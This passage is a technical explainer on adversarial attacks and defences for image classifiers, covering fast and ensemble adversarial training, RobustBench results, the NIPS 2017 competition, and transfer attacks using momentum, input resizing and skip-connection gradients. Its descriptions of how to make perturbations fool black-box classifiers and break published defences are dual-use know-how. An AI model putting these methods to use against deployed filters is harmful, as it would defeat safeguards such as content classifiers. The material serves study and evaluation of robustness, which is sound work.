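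Wong and colleagues describe their method as equally effective as PGD training, and it matches the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues originally reported. But PGD training with the same modern shortcuts scored over 4 points higher, so the extra steps still added some robustness.

These shortcuts also account for most of the reported saving in time. On Wong and colleagues' hardware, the original PGD code took about 83 hours. A smaller network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic let PGD training reach 45% robust accuracy in 17 minutes, and switching to a single step cut this to 6 minutes. On ImageNet, their method trained a ResNet-50 in 12 hours on four consumer GPUs, or about 49 GPU-hours. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the network had 55.45% clean accuracy and 30.18% robust accuracy.

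Tramèr and colleagues had already tried training on their own random-step attack, using MNIST. The model was over 90% accurate under that attack but only 18.0% accurate under 20-step PGD. Wong and colleagues trace the failure to the kind of random step. The attack moves every pixel value by half the budget twice, so each change ends up at −ε, 0 or ε, and the model is never trained on anything in between. On MNIST, switching to a random start drawn uniformly from the whole budget and taking a full gradient step raised average robust accuracy from 35% to 86% and made results far more consistent between training runs.

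The two zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs, a reasonably robust model loses all its accuracy under PGD while still doing well against the single-step attack. This looks like the degenerate minimum appearing partway through training. A developer can detect it with little extra compute by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch at the end of each epoch. When training was stopped at that point, the model whose training attacks started from the original image kept 38.86% robust accuracy, although its clean accuracy was only 71.14%.

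Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues argue that the training examples need to cover the whole budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects this, because PGD training with perturbations that did not cover the whole budget still reached 50.64% robust accuracy, about the same as ordinary PGD training. It argues instead that a random start makes the average perturbation shorter, and that a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. This explanation also fits the paper's finding that a random start stops working at larger budgets.

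*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the success of fast adversarial training to recovering from overfitting. It used FGSM without a random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the model collapsed. The model remained robust through several collapses. Training with a random start but without the switch to PGD collapsed after about 15,000 batches. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

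A random start therefore seems only to delay catastrophic overfitting, though the delay may be long enough for a 15-epoch run like Wong and colleagues'. In a longer run, the developer should keep checking the model with a multi-step attack.

### The best models in 2026

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the standard public ranking of robust classifiers. It generally admits only models with non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop inside the classifier, which excludes most defences that rely on obfuscated gradients.

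| Test set and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-18 by Wong and colleagues | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, the most robust | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 by Wong and colleagues | 55.62% | 26.24% |
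| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, the most robust of this design | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, the most robust | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The leading entries come from papers published in 2023 and 2024, so either progress has slowed or researchers have not submitted newer models. The best ImageNet model fails on about 40% of images at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Many of the transferred attacks on commercial systems used 12/255 or 16/255, three or four times the limit in this test.

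RobustBench does not list the computation used for training, but it can be roughly estimated from the recipe for the second-ranked ImageNet model, another Swin-L with 59.56% robust accuracy. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), the model's developers used three-step PGD for 300 epochs. With four gradient computations per batch, this equals about 1,200 epochs of ordinary training. Wong and colleagues' 15 epochs with a single-step attack equal about 30, many of them on smaller images. The Swin-L recipe therefore takes at least 40 times as many passes through the data, and each pass also requires a lot of computation because the network has 197 million parameters.

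Anyone can download the models in the ranking, including attackers looking for a surrogate. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates produced more effective attacks than ordinary surrogates, even against ordinary targets. Those targets averaged 26.58% accuracy under attacks from adversarially trained surrogates and 32.88% under attacks from ordinary ones. A company that publishes a robust model may therefore make other companies' classifiers easier to attack.

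Robustness within a per-pixel budget also doesn't ensure that a model classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four models used to make the images matched people's choices about half the time, but the design guarantees an average of 50% because exactly one model in each pair matches each choice. More informatively, 17 other robust models agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

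### The loss of clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on images that are not attacks, which are most of the images a deployed classifier receives. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of such images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists this trade-off among four main obstacles to using the method in practice, along with catastrophic overfitting, fairness and training time.

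Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same network would be without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower than that of ordinary models of the same or a similar design by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because Bunzel found an ordinary model of the same design for all 30 robust models, whereas more than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons at 8/255 rely on a similar design.

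The most robust models lose less clean accuracy, partly because they are large. Bunzel's ten most robust ImageNet models averaged 77.9% clean accuracy, 4.6 points below the median ordinary model and 13.1 points below the best one. Bunzel suggests that a business might accept a 2-point loss in exchange for robustness but find a model with a 10-point loss unusable.

Whether the premium is worth paying depends on how many uploads are attacks. The ordinary ResNet-50 and the most robust ResNet-50 in the ranking differ by 12.5 points on unaltered images and by 34.96 points under attack. If p is the share of uploads that are attacks, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall when

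34.96 · p > 12.5 · (1 − p)

This requires p to be above 26%, far more than most services are likely to see. If letting an attack through is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.4%. A nudity filter facing determined uploaders might exceed that, but a photo-sorting app probably wouldn't. The calculation assumes white-box attacks, which reduce the ordinary model's accuracy to zero. The ordinary model still classifies some transferred attacks correctly, so against these the robust model has a smaller advantage and the threshold is higher.

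Developers can reduce the loss of clean accuracy by training for a smaller perturbation budget. Wong and colleagues' ImageNet network had 60.90% clean accuracy when they trained it for 2/255, compared with 55.45% for 4/255. Developers can also combine a robust network with an ordinary one, though the operator then has to run two large networks on every upload. One combination in the RobustBench ranking has 95.23% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than the ordinary model listed there, and 68.06% robust accuracy. Another has 81.48% clean accuracy and 58.50% robust accuracy on ImageNet.

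Clean accuracy on a standard test set can also hide losses in particular conditions. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model classified 74.4% of pictures correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption, but for a road-sign classifier the result in fog may matter more than the average.

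## Ensemble adversarial training

Single-step adversarial training fails when a model learns to weaken the attacks computed on it. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which computes some of the training attacks on other, fixed models. The model being trained cannot influence these attacks, so it can lower its loss on them only by classifying the perturbed images better. Because attacks often transfer between models, an image that fools a fixed model is also a reasonable substitute for the worst image within the perturbation budget. Deployed classifiers with secret parameters also face attacks computed on other networks.

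If attacks on two fixed models both brighten the hypothetical one-pixel image from the previous section by 8 levels, the robust model has a loss of 0.2 on these attacks and on its own, so its average is 0.2. The degenerate model has a loss of 0.1 on its own attack but 3.0 on each of the other two, so its average is about 2.0. The new objective therefore strongly favours the robust model, whereas single-step training slightly favoured the degenerate one.

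Despite its name, ensemble adversarial training leaves the developer with only one model to deploy. The fixed models supply training images and can be deleted afterwards, so classifying an upload takes no more computation than before. In a voting ensemble, the operator runs several models on every upload and combines their answers. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) describes a large body of work on making the members of such ensembles differ, for example by training them to have perpendicular or opposed gradients, so that an adversarial example fools only a few of them. Voting works best when attacks don't transfer between members, whereas ensemble adversarial training needs attacks that do, because an attack that fools only the fixed model does little to train the new one.

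### The training algorithm

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels. Tramèr and colleagues used 50 machines, with 16 images on each.
2. Choose the source of the attack at random, either the model being trained or one of the fixed models.
3. Compute a single-step attack on that source for half of the images, and replace the originals with the perturbed versions.
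4. Compute the loss of the model being trained on the mixed batch, using the correct labels, and adjust its parameters to lower it.
5. Take the next batch and choose a source again.

The attack was the variant of FGSM that pushes an image towards its least likely label. Choosing the source at random lets the same photograph appear with different attacks in different epochs.

If there are n sources, including the model itself, the average loss on the attacked images is

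(1/n) · [L(θ, x_θ, y) + L(θ, x₁, y) + … + L(θ, xₙ₋₁, y)]

Here x_θ is the image attacked using the model being trained, and x₁ to xₙ₋₁ are the images attacked using the fixed models. Changing θ changes the attack only in the first term. With two fixed models, attacks on the model being trained produce 1/3 of the attacked images, or 1/6 of all training images. With three fixed models, the shares are 1/4 and 1/8.

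The method can also save computation. A fixed model's gradient at a given image never changes, so a developer can compute it once and store it. For a batch of 16, ordinary single-step training needs 16 gradients for the update and 8 for the attacks, 24 in total. With two fixed models and stored gradients, only one batch in three needs 8 new gradients for the attacks, so the average falls to 18.7 (22% fewer). With three fixed models it falls to 18 (25% fewer). FGSM uses only the signs of the gradients, which take up about 40 gigabytes per fixed model for ImageNet's 1.2 million training images at 299×299 pixels. A stored gradient is valid only for the exact image it was computed on, so this doesn't work if the developer crops or recolours the images differently in each epoch.

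Tramèr and colleagues kept all the models in memory rather than storing the gradients, which left room for only 16 images per machine instead of 32. Training Inception v3 took 280 epochs, compared with 187 for the earlier single-step version, partly because the batches were smaller and partly because the attacks were harder to learn.

### A guarantee with a condition

Domain adaptation is the study of models trained on some kinds of data and used on a different kind. Tramèr and colleagues applied a theorem from this field by treating the attacks from each fixed model as one kind of training data and the attacks of a future black-box attacker as the new kind. Informally, a model that resists the attacks used in training will also have limited error on the future attacks, provided the attacker is not much stronger, on average, than those used in training.

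The formal version holds with probability at least 1 − p:

R(future) ≤ R(training) + disc + 2C_N + O(√(ln(1/p) / N))

R(future) is the expected loss on the future attacks, and R(training) is the average loss on the N training attacks. C_N measures how flexible this type of model is, and shrinks as N grows. The discrepancy, disc, measures how much the future attacks differ from the training attacks. It compares how often two models of this type give the same label on images from a training attack with how often they do so on images from the future attack, and takes the largest gap that any pair of models can produce, averaged over the training attacks.

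Suppose a developer trains on attack images made with one fixed model, and some pair of models agrees on 95% of those images but on only 55% of the images from a future attack. The discrepancy is then at least 0.40. If the loss is the error rate, a model with 10% error in training could have 50% error or more on the future attack without contradicting the theorem.

The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on the condition. A developer cannot choose the future attacker, or measure the discrepancy for an attack that nobody has invented. Even for a known attack, the discrepancy may be close to 1 for large networks, which would make the bound useless. These networks are so flexible that some pair of them probably agrees on nearly all images from one attack and disagrees on nearly all images from the other. Tramèr and colleagues considered stronger guarantees out of reach for ImageNet at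 the time and relied on experiments instead.

### Testing with holdout models

A holdout model is one that the developer uses to generate test attacks but not training attacks. Testing only with attacks from the models used in training would not show whether the defence also works against an attacker who has a different surrogate model.

Tramèr and colleagues trained three networks on ImageNet, two Inception v3 networks and one Inception ResNet v2. The fixed models for the first Inception v3 were an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet v2. For the second, they added an ordinary Inception ResNet v2. The fixed models for the Inception ResNet v2 were ordinary versions of Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2. The holdout models were Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2.

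They ran five attack algorithms on each of the three holdout models and on all three together, which made 20 attacks. The algorithms were FGSM, its least-likely-label variant, the random-step attack, iterated FGSM and PGD. Each attack perturbed 10,000 random test images by at most 16/256. The last column gives the error rate under the most damaging of the 20 attacks.

| Network and training | Clean error | White-box single-step error | Worst transferred error |
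|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

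Subtracting the clean error gives the error added by the attack. For Inception v3, the worst transferred attack added 29.2 points after ordinary training, 18.8 after single-step training and 10.4 after ensemble adversarial training with two fixed models. For Inception ResNet v2, the figures were 24.8, 14.7 and 6.8. Ensemble adversarial training thus roughly halved the added error compared with single-step training, while raising clean error by 0.4 to 2.2 points.

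FGSM was the most damaging transferred attack. The multi-step and random-step attacks transferred less well, and attacking all three holdout models together did no better than attacking them separately. Results were similar with smaller budgets and with some other holdout models.

The 20 attacks were a less demanding test than they might seem, because the holdout models were closely related to the fixed ones. Inception v4 is the successor of Inception v3, and the 101-layer ResNet v2 is a deeper version of the 50-layer network. All three holdout models had also been trained in the ordinary way. Awad and colleagues later found that adversarially trained surrogates can be more effective, but in 2017 there was little reason to expect this, because single-step-trained networks had made poorer surrogates than ordinary ones. Tramèr and colleagues did test one defended source and found that the Inception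 v3 trained with two fixed models resisted attacks computed on the version trained with three.

The "worst" error also comes from a single attack applied to every image, so the share of images classified correctly under all 20 attacks may be lower than these figures imply. The tests used the attacks available in 2017, and a stronger transferred attack later reduced the best of these networks to 22% accuracy.

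These networks were not robust to white-box attacks either. Multi-step and random-step attacks computed on them succeeded about as often as those computed on the Inception v3 trained with single-step attacks. Ensemble adversarial training addresses only attacks computed on other models. This is a problem if a service returns scores, because an attacker can use them to estimate the gradient of the deployed model.

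### Why a third fixed model helped so little

Adding a third fixed model reduced Inception v3's worst transferred error from 34.0% to 33.4%. With 10,000 images, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Meanwhile, the white-box single-step error rose from 30.0% to 43.3%.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from generating attacks on models other than the one being trained, and that variety among the attacks adds little. With two fixed models, two-thirds of the attacked images come from other models. Adding a third fixed model raises the share only to three-quarters, and leaves the network with fewer attacks generated against itself to learn from.

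The rise in white-box error looks worse than it is, because a network with misleading gradients can have a low single-step error without being robust. Single-step training had cut the loss caused by a single-step attack from 19% to 7% of the loss caused by a multi-step attack. Ensemble training raised that share to 13% with two fixed models and 18% with three. With three models, the gradient was therefore nearly as useful to an attacker as before single-step training, which made white-box single-step attacks more effective. On the ensemble-trained networks, two gradient steps also worked better than a random step followed by a gradient step, as expected when gradients are informative.

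A search for separate directions of attack also suggests a real improvement. Tramèr and colleagues searched around each of 500 correctly classified images for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that each fooled the network. For the ordinary Inception v3, they found more than 50 such perturbations on 30% of the images. For the single-step-trained version, at budgets of 10/256 and above, they found none on about 80% of the images, but 90 or more on most of the others. For the version trained with two fixed models, they found many on only a small fraction of the images.

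Experiments on MNIST suggest that variety sometimes matters more. Tramèr and colleagues trained each of four small network designs twice, once with one fixed model of the same design and once with three fixed models of different designs. They then transferred 12 attacks from newly trained copies of all four designs at ε = 0.3. The table gives the worst error rates.

| Design | Single-step training | One fixed model | Three fixed models |
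|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| B, convolutional with random input removal | 8.9% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| C, convolutional with smooth units | 29.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| D, fully connected | 32.5% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

Design A got almost the whole benefit from one fixed model. Design D got worse with one fixed model and improved only with three, which also cut its average error over the 12 attacks from 28.0% to 15.6%. Design B had little to gain because its training randomly blanks out parts of the picture, which already varies the attacks and largely prevents the network from weakening them.

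The first one or two fixed models will therefore probably bring the largest improvement. Adding more may still help if they differ enough from those already in use, but only a holdout test can show whether it does.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

A researcher who tests their own defence may not look hard enough for an attack that breaks it. For NIPS 2017, a major machine-learning conference, Google Brain organised a competition in which separate teams wrote the attacks and the defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results.

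Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack and gave the resulting images to every defence. An attack program could not query the defences. It received a batch of 100 images and a maximum perturbation size, chosen at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, and had 500 seconds to perturb the images. The final round used 5,000 unpublished images in ImageNet's categories. There were 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks that finished without failing.

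The competition images were easier to classify than those in ImageNet's standard test set. The organisers had labelled them with an existing classifier and then checked the labels by hand, which favours images that are easy for classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues' Inception ResNet v2 correctly classified 97.9% of the unaltered images, compared with 79.8% of the standard test set.

That network ranked first of 70 defences in the first development round, with a score of 95.3% against 89.9% for the next best. Its developers then released it publicly, so anyone could compute white-box attacks on it. The organisers included it as a baseline in the final round, where it scored 77.3% and placed 56th. The most damaging attack in that round reduced its accuracy to 1.9%.

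Releasing the network gave attackers a much better surrogate. TsAIL, the team that won both attack tracks, computed its untargeted attack on eight networks, including all three ensemble-trained ones. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both tracks, used seven networks, including the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2. Huang kept the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks as holdouts. At 16/255, Huang's attack fooled the released Inception ResNet v2 on 87.4% of images and the two holdouts on 62.8% and 58.1%.

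In the original test, those two networks had an error rate of about a third under the worst transferred attack. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Huang used different images and counted only those that an ordinary Inception v3 classified correctly. The attack was also better in other ways, such as distorting the picture slightly at random before computing each gradient. But the gap is large. The theorem's condition excludes attackers "much stronger" than those used in training, and one had appeared within a few months.

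### Defences placed in front of the classifier

Most of the leading defences in the final round altered the image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. TsAIL won the defence track with a denoiser, a second neural network that tries to remove the perturbation. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) explains how it works.

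An ordinary denoiser learns to make its output match the original picture pixel by pixel. This worked poorly, because the small errors that remained grew as they passed through the classifier's layers. Liao and colleagues instead trained the denoiser to minimise

‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

where x is the original picture, x̂ is the denoised adversarial example and f_l is the classifier's output at a late layer l. The denoiser therefore learns to restore what the classifier computes from the picture, even if the pixels don't match. Its output actually contained more pixel noise than the adversarial examples did. The training set was 210,000 adversarial examples made from 30,000 photographs, far fewer than the 1.2 million photographs used for ensemble adversarial training.

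The table shows the accuracy of Inception v3 under attacks computed on a holdout model, Inception v4. The last row is for the version of the denoiser that compares the classifier's final scores.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-by-pixel denoiser | 75.3% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
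| Denoiser guided by the classifier | 76.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The competition entry combined denoising and ensemble adversarial training with a voting ensemble. It averaged the scores of four networks, each with its own denoiser, and two of the four were ensemble-trained networks from Tramèr and colleagues.

The second-placed team randomly resized and padded each picture before passing it to the released Inception ResNet v2. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the defence, which enlarges a 299×299 picture to a random size below 331×331, then adds black borders of random widths to bring it up to 331×331, with 12,528 possible results. A multi-step attack tends to rely on exact pixel positions, so a small shift can ruin it. One such attack reduced an ordinary Inception v3 to 0% accuracy, but adding the random layers raised accuracy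 on the same images to 96.9%. FGSM was less sensitive to the shift. At 10/255, the random layers raised Inception v3's accuracy from 33.0% to only 52.4%, whereas the ensemble-trained network with the random layers reached 94.3%. These tests used only images that all the networks had first classified correctly. The competition entry averaged its predictions over 30 random versions of each picture and scored 92.4%, compared with 77.3% for the released network alone.

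Yerkebulan Berdibekov took fourth place with a simpler method, a filter that replaces each pixel value with the median of a 2×2 block. Several adversarially trained networks then classify the filtered picture, and their predictions are averaged. Attacks computed on four such networks fooled the average of all four every time without the filter and 39% of the time with it. But against attacks computed on seven ordinary networks, the filter raised the error from 28.8% to 35.0%. It seems to have disrupted only the attacks aimed at the adversarially trained networks.

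All of these tests used attacks computed without the added defence. The protection can disappear when attackers take the defence into account. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0% at 4/255. Xie and colleagues had called an attack on all 12,528 random patterns computationally impossible. Their strongest attack on Inception v3 with random layers left it with 32.8% accuracy. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reduced this to 0.0% at about 8/255, even though it counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

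Those were white-box attacks, so they don't show that an outsider could do the same. But Athalye and Carlini argue that any serious attacker will consider what defences may be in place, and that a black-box attacker may know the method and lack only the parameters. Such an attacker could train a similar denoiser, or put random resizing in front of a surrogate. The competition did not test this, because the teams didn't know which defences they would face.

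### What the competition scores rewarded

After the competition, the organisers also calculated each defence's worst-case score, its accuracy under the attack that harmed it most. Kurakin and colleagues report both scores and the median time each defence took to classify 100 images.

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four networks with denoisers | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% | 51 s |
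| Random resizing and padding | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% | 126 s |
| Median filter | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% | 87 s |
| Random perturbation, by Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% | 17 s |
| Released network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% | 17 s |

Average scoring rewards a defence for doing well against many attacks, including weak ones. Many of the attacks were weak, since even the best targeted attack produced its chosen label only 40% of the time. The raw scores imply that the average covered 145 attacks, so each was worth about 0.7 points. The winner's 11.8% accuracy under one attack therefore lowered its score by only about 0.6 points compared with perfect accuracy. It led second place by 3.0 points, so it could have failed completely against about four more attacks and still won.

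Worst-case scoring ranks defences by their accuracy under the most damaging of the attacks tested. The 24th-placed defence, by Moraes, had the best worst-case score. It randomly perturbed each picture before giving it to the released Inception ResNet v2, and its accuracy stayed at 53.6% or higher, even under attacks that explicitly targeted that network.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that defences built on ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case. The evidence for this is mixed. The released network alone had a worst-case accuracy of 1.9%, while the winning entry, which also contained two ensemble-trained networks, had 11.8%. Moraes's result shows that the combination worked, but not how much the training contributed. Nobody had designed an attack against the random perturbation, so 53.6% is an upper limit on accuracy against a better-informed attacker.

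How attackers choose their methods determines whether a deployed classifier's average or worst-case score across attacks is more useful. The average is a fair guide to how many adversarial images will fool the classifier if many people each try something different. But if one attack works well and its code is public, most attackers may use it, and the worst-case score will be closer to what the operator sees.

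The attacks also kept improving. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) tested a new transferred attack on the top three defences and three baseline networks. The attack succeeded on 73.0% of images on average, compared with 66.4% for the attack that had won the competition. Researchers still test new attacks on the 2017 defences, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) lists ensemble adversarial training, the denoiser and random resizing among established defences.

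## Stronger transferred attacks and the accuracy that remains

Ensemble adversarial training looked strong in 2017 partly because transferred attacks were weak then. Multi-step attacks, which did the most harm to the surrogate, transferred poorly to other networks. Over the next three years, researchers found several ways to make them transfer better that needed little extra computation, and Tramèr and colleagues' best network lost most of its accuracy against these attacks.

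### Why extra steps can spoil a transferred attack

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compares computing an adversarial example to training a model, with the image in place of the model and the surrogates in place of the training data. An attacker who keeps adjusting an image to suit one surrogate can overfit the image to that surrogate, just as a model can overfit a small training set.

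They tested this on Inception v3 with attacks of one to ten steps. The ordinary multi-step attack soon fooled Inception v3 on almost every image, but it fooled other networks gradually less often as the number of steps increased. This is probably because an attack that always follows the current gradient can end up in a hole like the one Liu and colleagues found in VGG-16's correct region, where only the surrogate is wrong. It then stays there because the surrogate's loss is already high.

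### Momentum

Dong and colleagues' remedy was to make each step depend on all the earlier gradients as well as the current one:

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹), x − ε, x + ε)

Here g is a running total that starts at zero, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Dividing each gradient by this sum stops one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step, and setting it to 0 gives the ordinary attack. Transfer was best near μ = 1, where g is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far.

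Suppose an image has two pixel values, and the scaled gradients at the first two steps are (0.6, 0.4) and (−0.2, 0.8). The ordinary attack raises both values at the first step, then lowers the first value at the second, cancelling the earlier change. With μ = 1, the running total after the second step is (0.4, 1.2), so both values rise twice. This makes the path steadier and the final perturbation larger, and Dong and colleagues suggest that both effects help. The benefit of a larger perturbation is consistent with Mao and colleagues' finding that overall perturbation size predicted errors on cloud services well.

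The table gives success rates for attacks computed on an ordinary Inception v4 at 16/255. All the networks classified the 1,000 test photographs correctly before the attack. The ensemble-trained Inception v3 is the version with two fixed models.

| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, ensemble-trained | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
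| FGSM | 32.7% | 13.7% | 26.6% | 6.2% |
| Ten steps | 35.8% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 4.9% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 65.6% | 19.8% | 54.9% | 9.6% |

Adding momentum to the ten-step attack roughly doubled its success rate on all four networks. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 still classified more than 90% of the images correctly.

Attacks computed on several surrogates fooled the target more often. Liu and colleagues had averaged the surrogates' probabilities, but Dong and colleagues averaged the scores z that each network produces before the softmax and computed the loss from the result. With three surrogates and an ordinary Inception v3 as the target, this change raised the momentum attack's success from 83.3% to 87.9%. Dong and colleagues then attacked each ensemble-trained network in turn, using six other networks as surrogates. The attack fooled the two versions of Inception v3 on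 37.6% and 40.3% of images, and Inception ResNet v2 on 23.3%. Two of the six surrogates were also ensemble-trained, which probably helped, but anyone could download those networks.

The per-pixel limit had also made the attacks less successful. Dong and colleagues then limited only the root mean square change, to 16 brightness steps, so some pixels could change by more if others changed by less. The success rate against the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 rose from 23.3% to 56.4%.

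### Resizing, shifting and skip connections

Three later methods change how the attacker computes the gradient, and all of them can be combined with momentum.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* alters the picture before each gradient computation:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, T(xᵗ; p), y)), x − ε, x + ε)

With probability p, the function T resizes the picture at random and pads it with zeros in a random position; otherwise it leaves the picture unchanged. This makes the attack favour patterns that still work after resizing over those that work only at exact pixel positions. The second-placed defence in the NIPS 2017 competition had used the same operation to disrupt attacks. Setting p to 1 gave much higher success on other models but lower success on the surrogate, because the attacker never computed a gradient on the unresized picture. Rotation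 and flipping worked less well than resizing and padding.

A method that Yinpeng Dong and other researchers published in 2019 averages the gradient over shifted copies of the picture. Doing this exactly is expensive. Shifts of up to 7 pixels in each direction give 15 × 15 = 225 copies, each needing its own gradient. But a convolutional network responds to a slightly shifted picture in nearly the same way, so the gradient for the shifted picture is roughly the original gradient, shifted. The attacker can therefore compute one gradient and blur it:

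xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ + α · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)), x − ε, x + ε)

W is a small grid of weights with the largest in the middle, and the operation ∗ replaces each entry of the gradient with a weighted average of its neighbours.

*Skip Connections Matter* (2020) changes the route that the gradient takes through the surrogate. A ResNet consists of blocks that each compute z + f(z), where z is the block's input and f is a few layers known as the residual module. The skip connection is the path that carries z past those layers unchanged. For a one-dimensional z, the derivative of a block is 1 + f′(z). The method multiplies the second part by a decay factor γ between 0 and 1:

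1 + γ · f′(z)

Over two blocks the ordinary derivative is (1 + f₁′)(1 + f₂′) = 1 + f₁′ + f₂′ + f₁′f₂′. Multiplying each residual module's derivative by γ = 0.5 gives 1 + 0.5f₁′ + 0.5f₂′ + 0.25f₁′f₂′, so paths through more residual modules get less weight in the gradient. This changes the gradient the attacker follows but not the surrogate's predictions. The paper presents the improvement in transfer as a surprising empirical finding. The method works only on surrogates with skip connections, which rules out VGG-16.

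### The best ensemble-trained network falls to 22%

In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a note to their paper naming the skip-connection attack as the strongest so far. At 16/255, it reduced their most robust ImageNet network, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, to 22% accuracy, compared with 73% under the most damaging of their original 20 attacks.

The theorem in the original paper still holds, but the condition that future attackers would not be much stronger failed. The theorem bounds future error by the sum of the training error, the discrepancy between the training and future attacks, and some smaller terms. If the network's original worst transferred error, 27%, stands in for its error on the training attacks, then an error of 78% on the new attack means that the discrepancy and the smaller terms must add up to at least 0.51. The result would contradict the theorem only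 if the new attack caused this many errors while closely resembling the training attacks by the discrepancy measure.

Tramèr and colleagues add that their training still makes a network more robust to the new attacks than it would otherwise be. More recent measurements by Zhang and colleagues support this. Their attack looks for images where the loss is high and stays high if the image changes slightly, on the theory that such images depend less on the peculiarities of one surrogate. At each of ten steps, it samples 20 points near the current image and computes four gradients for each, for a total of 800 gradients per image, compared with 10 for the momentum attack.

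The comparison with earlier methods used Inception v4 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. GI-MI first takes several large trial steps to build up momentum. RAP and PGN are earlier attempts to find flat regions of the loss.

| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, ensemble-trained | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
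| GI-MI | 71.4% | 20.3% | 60.0% | 10.5% |
| RAP | 78.0% | 18.2% | 70.6% | 7.8% |
| PGN | 91.5% | 67.3% | 87.8% | 48.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 95.9% | 75.1% | 93.7% | 57.1% |

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 resisted the newest attack on about 43% of images, while the ordinary version resisted it on about 6%. For Inception v3 the figures are 25% and 4%. The training still helps, though much less than the 2017 results suggested. An attack that works better against ordinary networks doesn't necessarily work better against defended ones. RAP beat GI-MI on both ordinary networks but did worse on both ensemble-trained ones.

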